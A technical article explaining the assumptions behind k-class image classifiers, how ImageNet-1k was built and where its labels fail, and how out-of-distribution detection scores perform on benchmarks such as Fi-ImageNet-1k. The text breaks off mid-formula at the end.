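# The closed-world, i.i.d. and clean-data assumptions behind image classifiers, and how they fail in deployment

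## What a k-class image classifier assumes and what its test accuracy measures

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture. The standard design, the k-class classifier, assigns each image exactly one label from a fixed list of k classes. Developers train it on labeled photographs, then report its accuracy on a separate test set, which is the share of test images it labels correctly. Biologists use such models to name the animals in wildlife-camera pictures, and hospitals use them to look for signs of disease in photographs of the retina.

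The best-known test in the field is ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy on its 50,000 validation images is still the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Test accuracy reliably estimates how often a classifier will be right in use only if three assumptions hold. Every image must show exactly one of the listed classes (the closed-world assumption). The images used in training, testing and deployment must be independent draws from the same distribution (the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed"). The labels must be correct (the clean-data assumption). Any of these assumptions can fail without the accuracy figure showing it.

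### From an image to a label

To a computer an image is a grid of numbers, the brightness of red, green and blue at each point. A neural network puts that grid through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, and at the end of the chain stand k numbers, one for each class. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any real number, and a higher one means a better match with the class. The softmax function then turns the k logits z₁, …, zₖ into k positive numbers that sum to one:

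pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

The classifier outputs the class with the largest pᵢ, which is also the class with the largest logit because the exponential function is increasing.

Take a classifier with three classes, canoe, pier and fountain, and a photograph for which the network computes logits of 3, 1 and 0.

| Class | Logit z | exp(z) | Softmax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canoe | 3 | 20.086 | 0.844 |
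| Pier | 1 | 2.718 | 0.114 |
| Fountain | 0 | 1.000 | 0.042 |
| Sum | | 23.804 | 1.000 |

The label is "canoe", but the arithmetic alone does not establish an 84% chance that the picture shows a canoe. Softmax divides a total of one among the listed classes whatever the picture shows, with no share for "none of these". It also depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −7, −9 and −10 give the same 0.844 even though all three scores are now poor. This is part of the reason why a classifier can give a listed class a high value when the object in the picture is not on its list. If the photograph shows a canoe tied up at a pier, with logits of 3, 3 and 0, the values are 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024, and the program still has to return one label although both objects are in plain view.

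Training sets the network's constants. The software computes a loss for each training image, usually the negative logarithm of the softmax value of the recorded label, and adjusts the constants to lower the sum of these losses. If the photograph in the table is labelled "canoe", the loss is −ln 0.844, or 0.17. If it is labelled "pier", the loss is 2.17, and the adjustment pushes the network towards "pier". The procedure does not check whether the label matches the picture. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (Zhang, Liu and Suen, 2020) cites an experiment in which neural networks reached almost zero training error on labels that the researchers had scrambled at random. A good fit to the training labels is therefore not evidence that the labels are correct.

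### The three assumptions

Zhang and colleagues organise their review around the three assumptions and state each one formally. They write the training set as pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of an image and its label, and the test set as pairs (x̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ).

The closed-world assumption fixes the set of classes in advance, Ω = {1, 2, …, k}, and requires yᵢ ∈ Ω and ŷᵢ ∈ Ω for every i. Training can then divide the space of all possible images into k regions, so every image falls into one of them, even though most possible images belong to none of the classes. Zhang and colleagues call what lies beyond Ω the "open space". It contains outliers that belong to no class, samples of new classes that were absent from training, and adversarial samples, which someone has altered slightly to cause an error. *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects* (Warden, 2018) describes a phone app that detected plant diseases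 and did well on leaves, but reported a damaged crop when pointed at a computer keyboard. The keyboard is an unlisted-class image, one that shows none of the k classes, so the app had no correct output for it.

The condition yᵢ ∈ Ω also requires each image to show exactly one listed class, though Zhang and colleagues do not spell this out. A label yᵢ is one number between 1 and k, so it can record only one class. Let L(x) be the set of listed classes that an image x shows. A single label can be correct and complete only if L(x) has exactly one member. L(x) is empty for the keyboard and has two members for the canoe at the pier, where neither "canoe" nor "pier" is the full answer. Counting the canoe at the pier as a closed-world failure goes beyond Zhang and colleagues' wording, since their open space contains no images with several listed objects, but it follows from their notation. Volkov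 and colleagues make much the same point without the notation. They give the usual definition of image classification as assigning a single label from a fixed set of categories, then observe that pictures often violate it, either because they contain several objects or because one object has several valid labels, such as a cardigan made of wool.

The i.i.d. assumption has two halves. Independence means that the joint probability of all the samples is the product of their separate probabilities:

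p(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ) = p(x₁, y₁) · p(x₂, y₂) · … · p(xₙ, yₙ)

Identical distribution means that training and test samples come from the same distribution, which the review writes as an approximate equality, p(x, y) ≈ p(x̂, ŷ). Independence allows the training loss to be a sum with one term per image. Identical distribution gives reason to hope that a low error on the training images will carry over to the test images. For test accuracy to indicate accuracy in deployment, the images encountered there must also come from the same distribution, but the formula covers only the training and test sets.

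Both parts of the i.i.d. assumption, independence and identical distribution, are easy to violate. Zhang and colleagues mention that consecutive frames of a video are not independent, and neither are handwritten characters from one writer. Distributions can differ in how things look and in how often each class appears. Warden gives the example of an animal classifier that has a penguin class and is used in the Amazon jungle, where presumably every penguin it reports is a mistake. The appearance of penguins has not changed, but their frequency has dropped to zero.

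The third assumption of Zhang and colleagues, "clean and big data", requires well-labelled training data, and enough of them to cover the variations that occur. Only the clean part matters here. A small training set produces a poor classifier, but a correctly labelled test set will still show how poor it is, whereas wrong test labels make the measured accuracy unreliable. Zhang and colleagues mention only training labels, so the clean-data assumption is extended here to include test labels. It holds that each image has one correct label and that the dataset records it. The reference label is the label that the dataset records, whether right or wrong.

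The review also distinguishes three kinds of unclean data. Label noise is a sound image with the wrong label, and sample noise is a damaged or partly obscured image with the right label. Outlier noise is an image of something outside the listed classes that the dataset still labels as one of them, so it breaks both the closed-world and clean-data assumptions. The image of the canoe at the pier breaks both more mildly, because the reference label "pier" would not be false, but the image has no single correct label.

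### Top-1 accuracy and its margin of error

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images whose highest-scoring class matches the single reference label. Top-5 accuracy is more lenient and counts an image as correct if the reference label is among the five highest-scoring classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) explains why the ImageNet competition allowed this leniency, using a picture that contains both a strawberry and an apple but has only one label. A program that names the other fruit has made no real error. The well-known ImageNet accuracies of 84.7% for the network AlexNet in 2012 and 96.43% for its successor ResNet are top-5 figures, and the top-1 figures are lower.

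People care about top-1 accuracy because it estimates a probability, the probability a that the classifier will be right about the next image it receives. For each test image i, let Zᵢ be 1 if the predicted class equals the reference label and 0 if it does not. The accuracy on n test images is the average

â = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ) / n

and the argument from â to a runs as follows.

1. The probability a is the chance that the predicted class equals the class shown. There is such a thing as "the class shown" only if each image shows exactly one listed class. This step uses the closed-world assumption.
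2. A test set registers agreement with the reference label. Agreement amounts to being right only if the reference label is correct, so this step uses the clean-data assumption.
3. If the test images follow the same distribution as the images met in use, each Zᵢ has expected value a, and so has their average â. This is the identical-distribution half of the i.i.d. assumption. Independence plays no part yet, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values in any case.
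4. Since Zᵢ can only be 0 or 1, its variance is a(1 − a). For independent terms the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances, and the variance of â is therefore a(1 − a)/n. This is the independence half.
5. For large n the central limit theorem, which in its standard form needs independence again, makes the distribution of â nearly normal. About 95% of the time â will then lie within 1.96 standard deviations of a. Putting the measured â in place of the unknown a gives the margin of error:

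margin = 1.96 · √( â(1 − â) / n )

For an accuracy of 90% on 50,000 images, the quantity under the root is 0.9 × 0.1 / 50,000 = 0.0000018. Its root is 0.00134, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.0026, or about 0.26 percentage points either way. The 95% interval therefore runs from 89.74% to 90.26%. With 500 images, the same accuracy would have a margin of 2.6 points. A single ImageNet class has 50 validation images, which gives a margin of roughly 8 points, so claims about a model's accuracy on one class, such as a particular breed of dog, deserve some caution.

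The formula agrees with a published interval. Russakovsky and colleagues report a top-5 error of 6.66% for GoogLeNet on the competition's 100,000 test images, with a 99.9% confidence interval from 6.40% to 6.92%. They computed the interval with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test set, with replacement, and measures how much the error varies among them. For 99.9% confidence, the formula's multiplier is 3.29 instead of 1.96, which gives a margin of 0.26 points on either side and the same interval to two decimal places. This agreement checks only the arithmetic, because a bootstrap that redraws single images assumes they are independent, as the formula does.

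Dependence between images can widen the margin of error. If the 50,000 images were 5,000 bursts of ten nearly identical frames, and the classifier got each burst entirely right or entirely wrong, the test set would hold only 5,000 independent results. The correct margin would then be 0.83 points, about three times what the formula gives for 50,000.

The derivation assumes nothing about the training set, so test accuracy is a fair estimate of a whatever images the classifier learned from, provided that the test images resemble those met in use. A match between training and test images helps explain why accuracy is high, but it doesn't make the estimate more trustworthy. The derivation does assume that the classifier was fixed before anyone looked at the test results. If a team tests fifty models on the same images and keeps the best, it has selected partly for luck, and the winning model's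 test accuracy tends to overestimate a.

The margin accounts only for random sampling error. If an assumption fails in one of steps 1 to 3, â converges to a number other than a, or there is no single a for it to converge to, and a larger test set does not help. A million images would reduce the margin for an accuracy of 90% to 0.06 percentage points, but would not reduce the share of wrong labels.

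### The making of ImageNet-1k

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) introduced a dataset built on WordNet, a lexical database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms, called synsets, and arranges these in a hierarchy. The plan was to collect an average of 500 to 1,000 clean images for most of WordNet's 80,000 synsets. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang and colleagues, 2019) counts 14,197,122 images of 21,841 concepts in the whole collection. People who say a model was "trained on ImageNet" typically mean ImageNet-1k, the much smaller 2012 benchmark that the competition's organisers derived from this collection, as the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out.

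ImageNet's makers collected images from the web by sending each class's WordNet synonyms to several search engines, in several languages. They also ran queries that added the name of the parent class, such as "whippet dog" for the class "whippet" (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020, *From ImageNet to Image Classification*). Each image's proposed label was the synset behind the query that had found it.

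The makers then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to check the proposals. Workers saw one concept at a time, such as Burmese cat, with its WordNet definition, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of candidate images. They selected every image that contained an object of that class, with explicit instructions to ignore clutter and occlusion. Several workers saw each grid, and an image entered the dataset if a convincing majority had selected it. The workers never chose between classes and, as Tsipras and colleagues stress, did not even know what the other classes were.

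The workers who labeled ImageNet judged whether a picture contained a given object, such as a pier, but a classifier has to choose one of a thousand classes. A worker who sees a canoe at a pier rightly says yes to "pier", and the canoe goes unrecorded. Nobody checked that each image showed exactly one listed class, as the closed-world assumption requires. The workers did catch some of the labeling errors that would violate the clean-data assumption. They would reject a fountain offered as a pier, for example, but near misses got through. ImageNet-1k has 24 breeds of terrier, and a worker who is asked about one breed and has never heard of the other 23 will tend to accept any terrier, which then keeps the label of the search that found it.

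The resulting errors are systematic. WordNet defines "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but web searches for the phrase also return tigers. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) report that OpenCLIP, a model that classifies by comparing an image with written class names, labelled 23.8% of the class's training images "tiger", which is a separate class in ImageNet-1k. They consider this a fair estimate of the share of real tigers. Russakovsky and colleagues report 99.7% average precision for the labelling, which is hard to reconcile with Volkov and colleagues' judgement that about 12% of the original validation labels are incorrect. A likely explanation is that a quality check that uses the same yes-or-no question the workers answered will also repeat their mistakes.

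The i.i.d. assumption has its own weak point in the calendar. The training images come from the original ImageNet. The makers gathered the images for evaluation separately, up to three years later, by a process meant to copy the first one, and split them at random into 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images. The random split makes the validation and test images alike by design, but nothing comparable ties either set to the training images. (The labels of the test images are not public, which is why almost everyone reports results on the validation set.)

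Kisel and colleagues found that the class "canoe" consists mainly of canoes in the training set, with many kayaks and other boats among them, but entirely of kayaks in the validation set. Of the 50 validation images of "planetarium", 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires, so the test of that class is largely a test on one building, and the 50 images carry much less information than 50 independent ones would. Kisel and colleagues suggest that the shift between the two sets could even count as a feature, since training images and real-world images are never i.i.d. That view is reasonable for a training exercise, but it doesn't make the margin of error valid for any particular use, because differing from the training set doesn't make a test set resemble the images in that use. The validation set also has 50 images for every class, so the accuracy figure gives planetariums and T-shirts equal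 weight, even where one is much more common than the other.

ImageNet-1k is unusual mainly in how closely people have examined it. The same assumptions have failed on other datasets and in working systems:

| Case | Assumption that fails | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifiers shown objects outside their 1,000 classes | Closed-world | The image shows none of the listed classes |
| The 2018 crash of an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona | Closed-world | A pedestrian pushing a bicycle did not fit the system's fixed list of road objects |
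| ImageNet photographs that show several listed objects | Closed-world, and with it clean-data | Several labels are valid and the dataset records one |
| A second ImageNet test set built by the same recipe | i.i.d. (identical distribution) | The new images differ from the old ones despite the shared recipe |
| Wildlife cameras moved to new places | i.i.d. (both halves) | Backgrounds change, and pictures from one camera resemble each other |
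| Retinal screening taken from the laboratory to clinics | i.i.d. (identical distribution) | Photographs taken in clinics differ from those used in development |
| CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes | Clean-data | Some reference labels are wrong, and on some images people disagree |

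## ImageNet classifiers shown objects outside their thousand classes

The Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, is not among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, but an ImageNet classifier will still give every photograph of one a label from its list. To prevent this, a developer can add a step that decides whether to reject an image instead of labelling it. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and here the images to reject are those of unlisted classes. Most methods leave the trained classifier unchanged, compute a score for each image from the classifier's internal numbers, and reject the image if the score falls below a threshold. The obvious score is the largest softmax value, often called the model's confidence.

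### Why softmax cannot answer "none of these"

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, because a number c added to every logit cancels:

exp(zᵢ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = exp(c) · exp(zᵢ) / (exp(c) · Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = pᵢ

An image that matches no class well has low logits for every class, but softmax cancels out their overall level. Training does not fix this, because the loss depends on the logits only through softmax. Every training image also has one of the thousand labels, so the network is never penalized for being confident about images of anything else.

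With k classes, the largest softmax value can fall to 1/k, which is 0.001 for ImageNet-1k. But a low value indicates only that the top listed classes scored similarly. It can be low for a canoe at a pier, because both are listed classes, and high for an object that belongs to no listed class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained only to tell cars from trucks. If the features that separate trucks from cars also match something in a picture of a dog, the model may confidently label the dog a truck.

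### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of networks gives high confidence on strange inputs. These networks are built from linear layers and the ReLU function, max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. For almost any input x, multiplying x by a large enough number α brings the softmax value of some class as close to 1 as one likes.

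1. ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so the whole network is linear in pieces. The space of inputs divides into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and within each region the logits are f(x) = Vx + a, where V is a matrix with one row vᵢ per class and a is a constant vector.
2. As α grows, the point αx moves outwards along a straight ray. A ray that leaves a convex region cannot come back to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so from some α onwards the ray stays in one region for good.
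3. In that region the logit of class i is α⟨vᵢ, x⟩ + aᵢ, a straight line in α with slope ⟨vᵢ, x⟩. Let m be the class with the steepest slope. If no two rows of V are identical, ties for the steepest slope occur only for a vanishingly small set of inputs.
4. The softmax value of class m is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α⟨vₘ − vᵢ, x⟩ + aᵢ − aₘ)), with the sum over all other classes. Every exponent goes to minus infinity as α grows, so the value goes to 1.

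If two classes have equal constants and slopes that differ by 0.5, the softmax value of the leading class is 0.62 at α = 1 and 0.993 at α = 10. Dividing all logits by a fixed "temperature", a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means that α must be larger to reach the same softmax value.

The theorem requires that no region has two identical rows in V. This condition is mild, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks it. The theorem also requires that inputs can grow without limit, which is a more serious restriction. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. It also excludes vision transformers, a newer design whose layers are not piecewise linear. Some classifiers behave differently far from the training images. The same paper proves that the class probabilities of radial basis function networks approach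 the uniform value 1/k there, because their logits fade to zero with distance.

To see whether something similar happens when pixel values stay within the allowed range, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, then clipped the pixels back to that range. Networks trained normally on four small-image datasets still had a confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of the clipped images. Confidence was also high on ordinary photographs from other datasets. A network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a companion set with other classes.

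One attempted remedy was to train the network to give uniform softmax values on noise and on the variants of noise that made it most confident. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence on noise to 0.10, the minimum possible with ten classes. Its confidence on CIFAR-100 stayed at 0.76, so low confidence on noise evidently does not carry over to photographs that resemble the training images.

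### Three rejection scores

Some published scores use the logits, and others use the features, which are the list of numbers h(x) that the second-to-last layer outputs and the last layer uses to compute the logits. For the three scores below, a higher value favours accepting the image.

The maximum softmax probability is the largest softmax value:

s(x) = max over i of pᵢ

The energy score uses the level of the logits that softmax discards. The energy of an image is −log Σ exp(zᵢ), and the score is its negative:

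s(x) = log( exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ) )

For the classifier with the classes canoe, pier and fountain, the two scores come apart:

| Image | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canoe | 3, 1, 0 | 0.844 | 3.17 |
| Poor match with every class | −7, −9, −10 | 0.844 | −6.83 |
| Canoe at a pier | 3, 3, 0 | 0.488 | 3.72 |

The softmax score cannot separate the first two images, and a threshold on it would reject the canoe at the pier before either of them. The energy score gets all three right. But it depends on the overall level of the logits, and the training loss does not. Training therefore does not require that level to be higher for listed classes than for other things, and experiments are needed to find out whether it is.

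The third score measures distance in feature space. From the training images one computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that records how widely the features spread around their class means in each direction. The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, in units of that spread:

s(x) = − min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

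Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with variances 4 and 0.25. An image two units from the mean along the first feature has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4/4 = 1, while an image two units away along the second has 4/0.25 = 16. The second image is far more unusual, although both are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean. A recent variant, Mahalanobis++, scales every feature vector to length one before computing the distance.

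### FPR@95 and AUROC

Any score needs a threshold, and a stricter threshold rejects more unlisted-class images at the price of more listed-class ones. FPR@95 fixes that price. The tester sets the threshold so that 95% of listed-class images pass, then reports the share of unlisted-class images that pass as well. Lower is better, and a score made of random numbers would get 95%. ("FPR" stands for false positive rate, a false positive being an unlisted-class image that the detector accepts.)

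The other usual measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (AUROC), does not require choosing a threshold. The receiver operating characteristic is a curve that plots the share of listed-class images accepted against the share of unlisted-class images accepted as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen listed-class image scores higher than a randomly chosen unlisted-class image. It is 1 if the scores separate the two groups perfectly and 0.5 if they are random.

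If three listed-class images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two unlisted-class images score 0.7 and 0.3, the listed-class image scores higher in five of the six listed-unlisted pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. But a threshold low enough to keep all three listed-class images also accepts one of the two unlisted-class images. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so a detector can have a fairly good AUROC and a poor FPR@95.

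### Unlisted images inside ImageNet's own validation set

Measuring either quantity requires images that certainly show none of the listed classes. Most test sets take these images from other collections. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) takes them from the ImageNet-1k validation set, where some images show no listed class but were given a listed label by mistake. Zhang and colleagues call such images outlier noise in their review.

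The candidates came from Volkov and colleagues' reannotation of all 50,000 validation images, which had left 2,597 images without a class. Its annotators had marked 474 of them as showing no ImageNet-1k class and 2,123 as uncertain. For each candidate, Rozumnyi and colleagues gave their own annotators five kinds of evidence:

- a free description of the image by GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model;
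- the results of a reverse image search, which often lead to the original web page;
- the original ImageNet label;
- the listed classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image;
- the listed classes to which the reannotators had often moved other images with the same original label.

To check the images, two annotators who knew the full list of classes independently labeled each one as unlisted, containing a listed object, or ambiguous. They could label an image unlisted only if no object of any listed class was visible anywhere in it and they could name what it did show. If the two agreed, their label became final. A third annotator then joined them to review the disagreements, and they labeled an image ambiguous if they could not reach full agreement.

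The result was 655 unlisted-class images of 522 different things, 962 images that contained a listed object, and 980 ambiguous ones. Of the 474 images that the earlier annotators had placed outside ImageNet's classes, 197 contained a listed object, which suggests how hard it is to know a list of a thousand classes. A little over half of the 655 show a close relative of the class on the label, such as a black-footed cat labelled "lynx" or a concert tuba labelled "French horn". The Denison barb was labelled "electric ray". Others are further off, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool" and a pattern of hexagons labelled "honeycomb".

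Rozumnyi and colleagues then combined eight supervised classifiers, trained on ImageNet's labels, with 21 rejection scores. The lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%, which came from pairing a Mahalanobis score with a linear classifier on top of DINOv3-7B, a network with 6.7 billion parameters. For ResNet50, an older and much smaller network, no score got below 80.2%. The energy score beat the maximum softmax probability on seven of the eight classifiers, but its FPR@95 remained high on all of them. None of 22 further classifiers got below 64.4%.

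The most accurate of the eight classifiers was EVA-02, which was right on 91.5% of the validation images under the corrected labels. Its results on several test sets show how much the choice of unlisted images matters:

| Unlisted-class images | Number | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNat-OOD Plants | 10,000 | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% | 96.2% |
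| IN1k-OOD | 50,000 | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 84.2% |

Each figure comes from whichever of the 21 scores did best on that test set, so a user who had to choose a score in advance would probably do somewhat worse. Fi-ImageNet-1k has only 655 images, which gives its 65.0% a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points either way. That is too large to rank EVA-02 against DINOv3-7B, but small compared with the gap between 65.0% and NINCO's 16.9%. The test sets in the bottom two rows differ by 17 points in FPR@95, a difference not reflected in their nearly identical AUROCs.

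The 65% applies only to the unlisted objects most easily mistaken for a listed class, because every image in Fi-ImageNet-1k had already got past the workers who checked ImageNet's labels. The figure may also be high because the training images contain similar errors. ImageNet's makers gathered them by much the same search and check, so the training images of "electric ray" may well include other fish, which a network trained on those labels would have learned to accept. Errors in the training labels cannot be the whole explanation, because models that never trained on ImageNet's labels also do badly.

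### What a list of unlisted names adds

Vision-language models turn an image and a written name into two lists of numbers and measure the similarity between them. To classify an image, they compare it with the 1,000 class names and apply softmax to the similarities. When scores were computed from these 1,000 similarities alone, the best of the eight vision-language models that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested had an FPR@95 of 71.8%.

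Such a model has one advantage over a supervised classifier, in that anyone can add names to its list without retraining. A method called NegLabel uses this to give the model something like a "none of these" option. It adds "negative" names, which are names of things outside the listed classes. Let a(x, t) = exp(sim(x, t)/0.01), where sim is the similarity between image x and name t. The score is the share of the total that falls on listed names:

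s(x) = Σ a(x, listed names) / ( Σ a(x, listed names) + Σ a(x, negative names) )

Suppose a photograph of a black-footed cat has a similarity of 0.30 with "lynx", 0.26 with the next listed name and much less with the rest. Softmax over the listed names gives "lynx" a value of 0.98. Adding "black-footed cat" to the negative names, with a similarity of 0.32, lowers the NegLabel score to 0.12, and the detector can reject the image. The score stays high if nobody adds that name.

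What matters then is where the negative names come from. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several sources, from WordNet to lists written by GPT-5.4:

| Negative names | Mean FPR@95, eight models | FPR@95, best model (SigLIP2-g) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| 5,000 WordNet entries, chosen to be unlike the listed classes | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| 500 outlier categories from GPT-5.4 | 70.2% | 64.6% |
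| 20 near neighbours of each listed class from GPT-5.4 | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| The WordNet entries and the near neighbours together | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| The 522 true names | 13.8% | 6.0% |

The bottom row is an "oracle", a test that uses the answers, so it can't be deployed, but it helps to locate the difficulty. If the model produced the same numbers for a black-footed cat and a lynx, no list of names could separate the two. With the true names, the error falls to 6%, so the image information is mostly there, and the 51% error arises mostly because the right name is missing from the list.

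If the list contains the true name of every object in the test that falls outside the thousand classes, and little else, the task becomes ordinary classification with about 1,500 classes, and the closed-world assumption holds again. A real user would have to guess those names beforehand, and longer lists do not reliably make up for poor guesses. When Rozumnyi and colleagues pooled ten rounds of GPT-5.4's suggestions, the mean error on Fi-ImageNet-1k levelled off near 59% with 20 to 40 names per class and rose to 60.9% with all of them. The best kind of name also depends on which objects appear. On the plant photographs of iNat-OOD Plants, the mean FPR@95 was 1.2% with the WordNet entries and 40.4% with the near neighbours. GPT-5.4 also supplied part of the evidence for the true labels, so its lists may suit this test set a little better than they would suit another.

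### What the benchmarks measure

An error rate for images outside the thousand classes means little if the images contain objects from those classes. In 2023 Julian Bitterwolf, Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein checked 400 images from each of eleven popular test sets and removed every image that contained an ImageNet-1k object. This left 2,715 of the 4,400 images, and only 153 of the 400 from Places, a set of scene photographs. They published the check together with NINCO, a test set whose images they had inspected one by one.

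On a contaminated test set, a detector is marked wrong for correctly accepting a picture that contains a listed object. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the average FPR@95 of EVA-02 fell from 22.6% on the full sets to 12.2% on the cleaned samples. On the Species set, it fell from 40.2% to 15.1%. Much of the apparent failure to reject unknown objects was therefore correct acceptance of known ones. Fi-ImageNet-1k should largely avoid this fault, because its annotators had to rule out a listed object anywhere in the picture.

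Benchmarks can also make detectors look better than they are. Developers fit some detectors' settings, or even their whole decision rules, on images of unlisted classes, and usually test those detectors on other images from the same collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, point out that a rule can pass this test by recognising the collection, for instance by its typical subjects, without recognising unfamiliar objects in general. They compared the usual procedure, fitting a detector on half of a collection and testing it on the other half, with a stricter one, fitting it on several collections and testing it on a different one.

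A linear rule fitted on the features of ImageNet classifiers reached an AUROC of 98.9% under the usual procedure and 91.7% under the stricter one. A simple score that needed no fitting reached 89.1%, so about three quarters of the apparent gain from fitting came from recognising the collection. On CIFAR-100 the fitted rule fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the unfitted score's 80.8%.

This finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Lee and Kang found no inflation when they chose one constant on a separate validation collection, as most developers do. Other developers choose settings without real collections. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, for example, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) chose their detector's settings on images of random noise. The Mahalanobis score as defined above needs only listed-class training images, so it cannot be inflated in this way.

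A difference in where images come from can still help a detector that was never fitted to that difference. Photographs from another collection may differ from ImageNet's in style or resolution, and a detector's score can respond to those differences instead of to the object. Rozumnyi and colleagues suggest this may be a weakness of NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, whose unlisted images come from outside the ImageNet-1k collection process. Fi-ImageNet-1k's images come from the same source as the images of listed classes, which could account for some of the gap between 16.9% and 65.0%. The rest would come from how closely the objects resemble listed classes.

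In their results, the softmax score's mean FPR@95 across the eight vision-language models was 83.1% on the images that show a close relative of the labelled class, 75.6% on the remaining Fi-ImageNet-1k images and 60.9% on NINCO. The close relationship between classes thus explains only part of the difficulty. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a shared origin, however, because the remaining images had also fooled ImageNet's checkers.

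Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which a cleaner test set would not resolve. A score based on logits measures how unsure the model is about which listed label to assign, and a score based on features measures how far the image's features are from those of the training images. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution, and they argue that this mismatch causes errors that a better formula cannot remove.

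Their simplest demonstration uses a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. It classified these with 95% accuracy, but when they showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. To test logit scores, they used ImageNet photographs that show several listed objects. The models were rightly unsure about these, and the scores barely separated them from images of unlisted classes (AUROC around 0.6).

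The obvious repair is to train the network with an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues did this for a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "everything else". The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, and failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another repair is to model the distribution of listed-class images and reject whatever is improbable under it. Bayes' rule shows what this leaves out. If p(x) is the density of listed-class images, q(x) that of unlisted-class images and π the unlisted share of the input, then

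P(unlisted | x) = π · q(x) / ( π · q(x) + (1 − π) · p(x) )

A perfect model of p(x) still leaves q(x) unknown, and q(x) describes whatever people will point the camera at.

This objection seems sound to me only up to a point. It proves that failure is possible, but how often failure occurs has to be measured.

The three-class network fails nearly completely because it learned so little. A network trained on a thousand classes, or on a large part of the web, has more features, and Li and colleagues tried to measure how much of the failure remains in such networks. To approximate the best possible feature-based detector, they trained a linear classifier on the features of images from both listed and unlisted classes. Even with DINOv2's largest network, this classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect, and the best real detector did worse.

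The experiment doesn't quite establish their claim that the shortfall is irreducible. A nonlinear detector might do better than their stand-in. The stand-in's measured performance may also be too high, because they trained and tested it on images from the same collection, and Lee and Kang found that detectors trained and tested this way were recognising the collection.

*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) averages softmax scores from several layers of CLIP, a vision-language model, to use information that the usual last-layer scores leave out. For one version of CLIP, this lowered the mean FPR@95 over four test sets from 42.3% to 30.7%, but the rate on one of them, a set of scenes, rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. Averaging helped networks trained on class labels only a little.

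In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) defend the scores differently, arguing that whether a score works depends predictably on how a network arranges its features. Their example is the Mahalanobis score, which was unstable on ImageNet until researchers normalised the features. In tests on small-image datasets, they could shortlist good scores for a new network using only measurements on its training data.

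Neither result refutes Li and colleagues. A better score or layer recovers information that the network has kept, but in their case of dogs and cats, it kept none. The 6% that vision-language models reach with the true names is consistent with both views. It shows that broad training can preserve the relevant information, but also that a detector needs some description of the unlisted objects to use it.

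### How many accepted images are unlisted

FPR@95 is a share of the unlisted-class images. A user is more likely to care about a share of the accepted images, namely how many of the pictures that receive a label show nothing on the list. That depends on π, the unlisted share of the input:

unlisted share of accepted images = FPR · π / ( FPR · π + 0.95 · (1 − π) )

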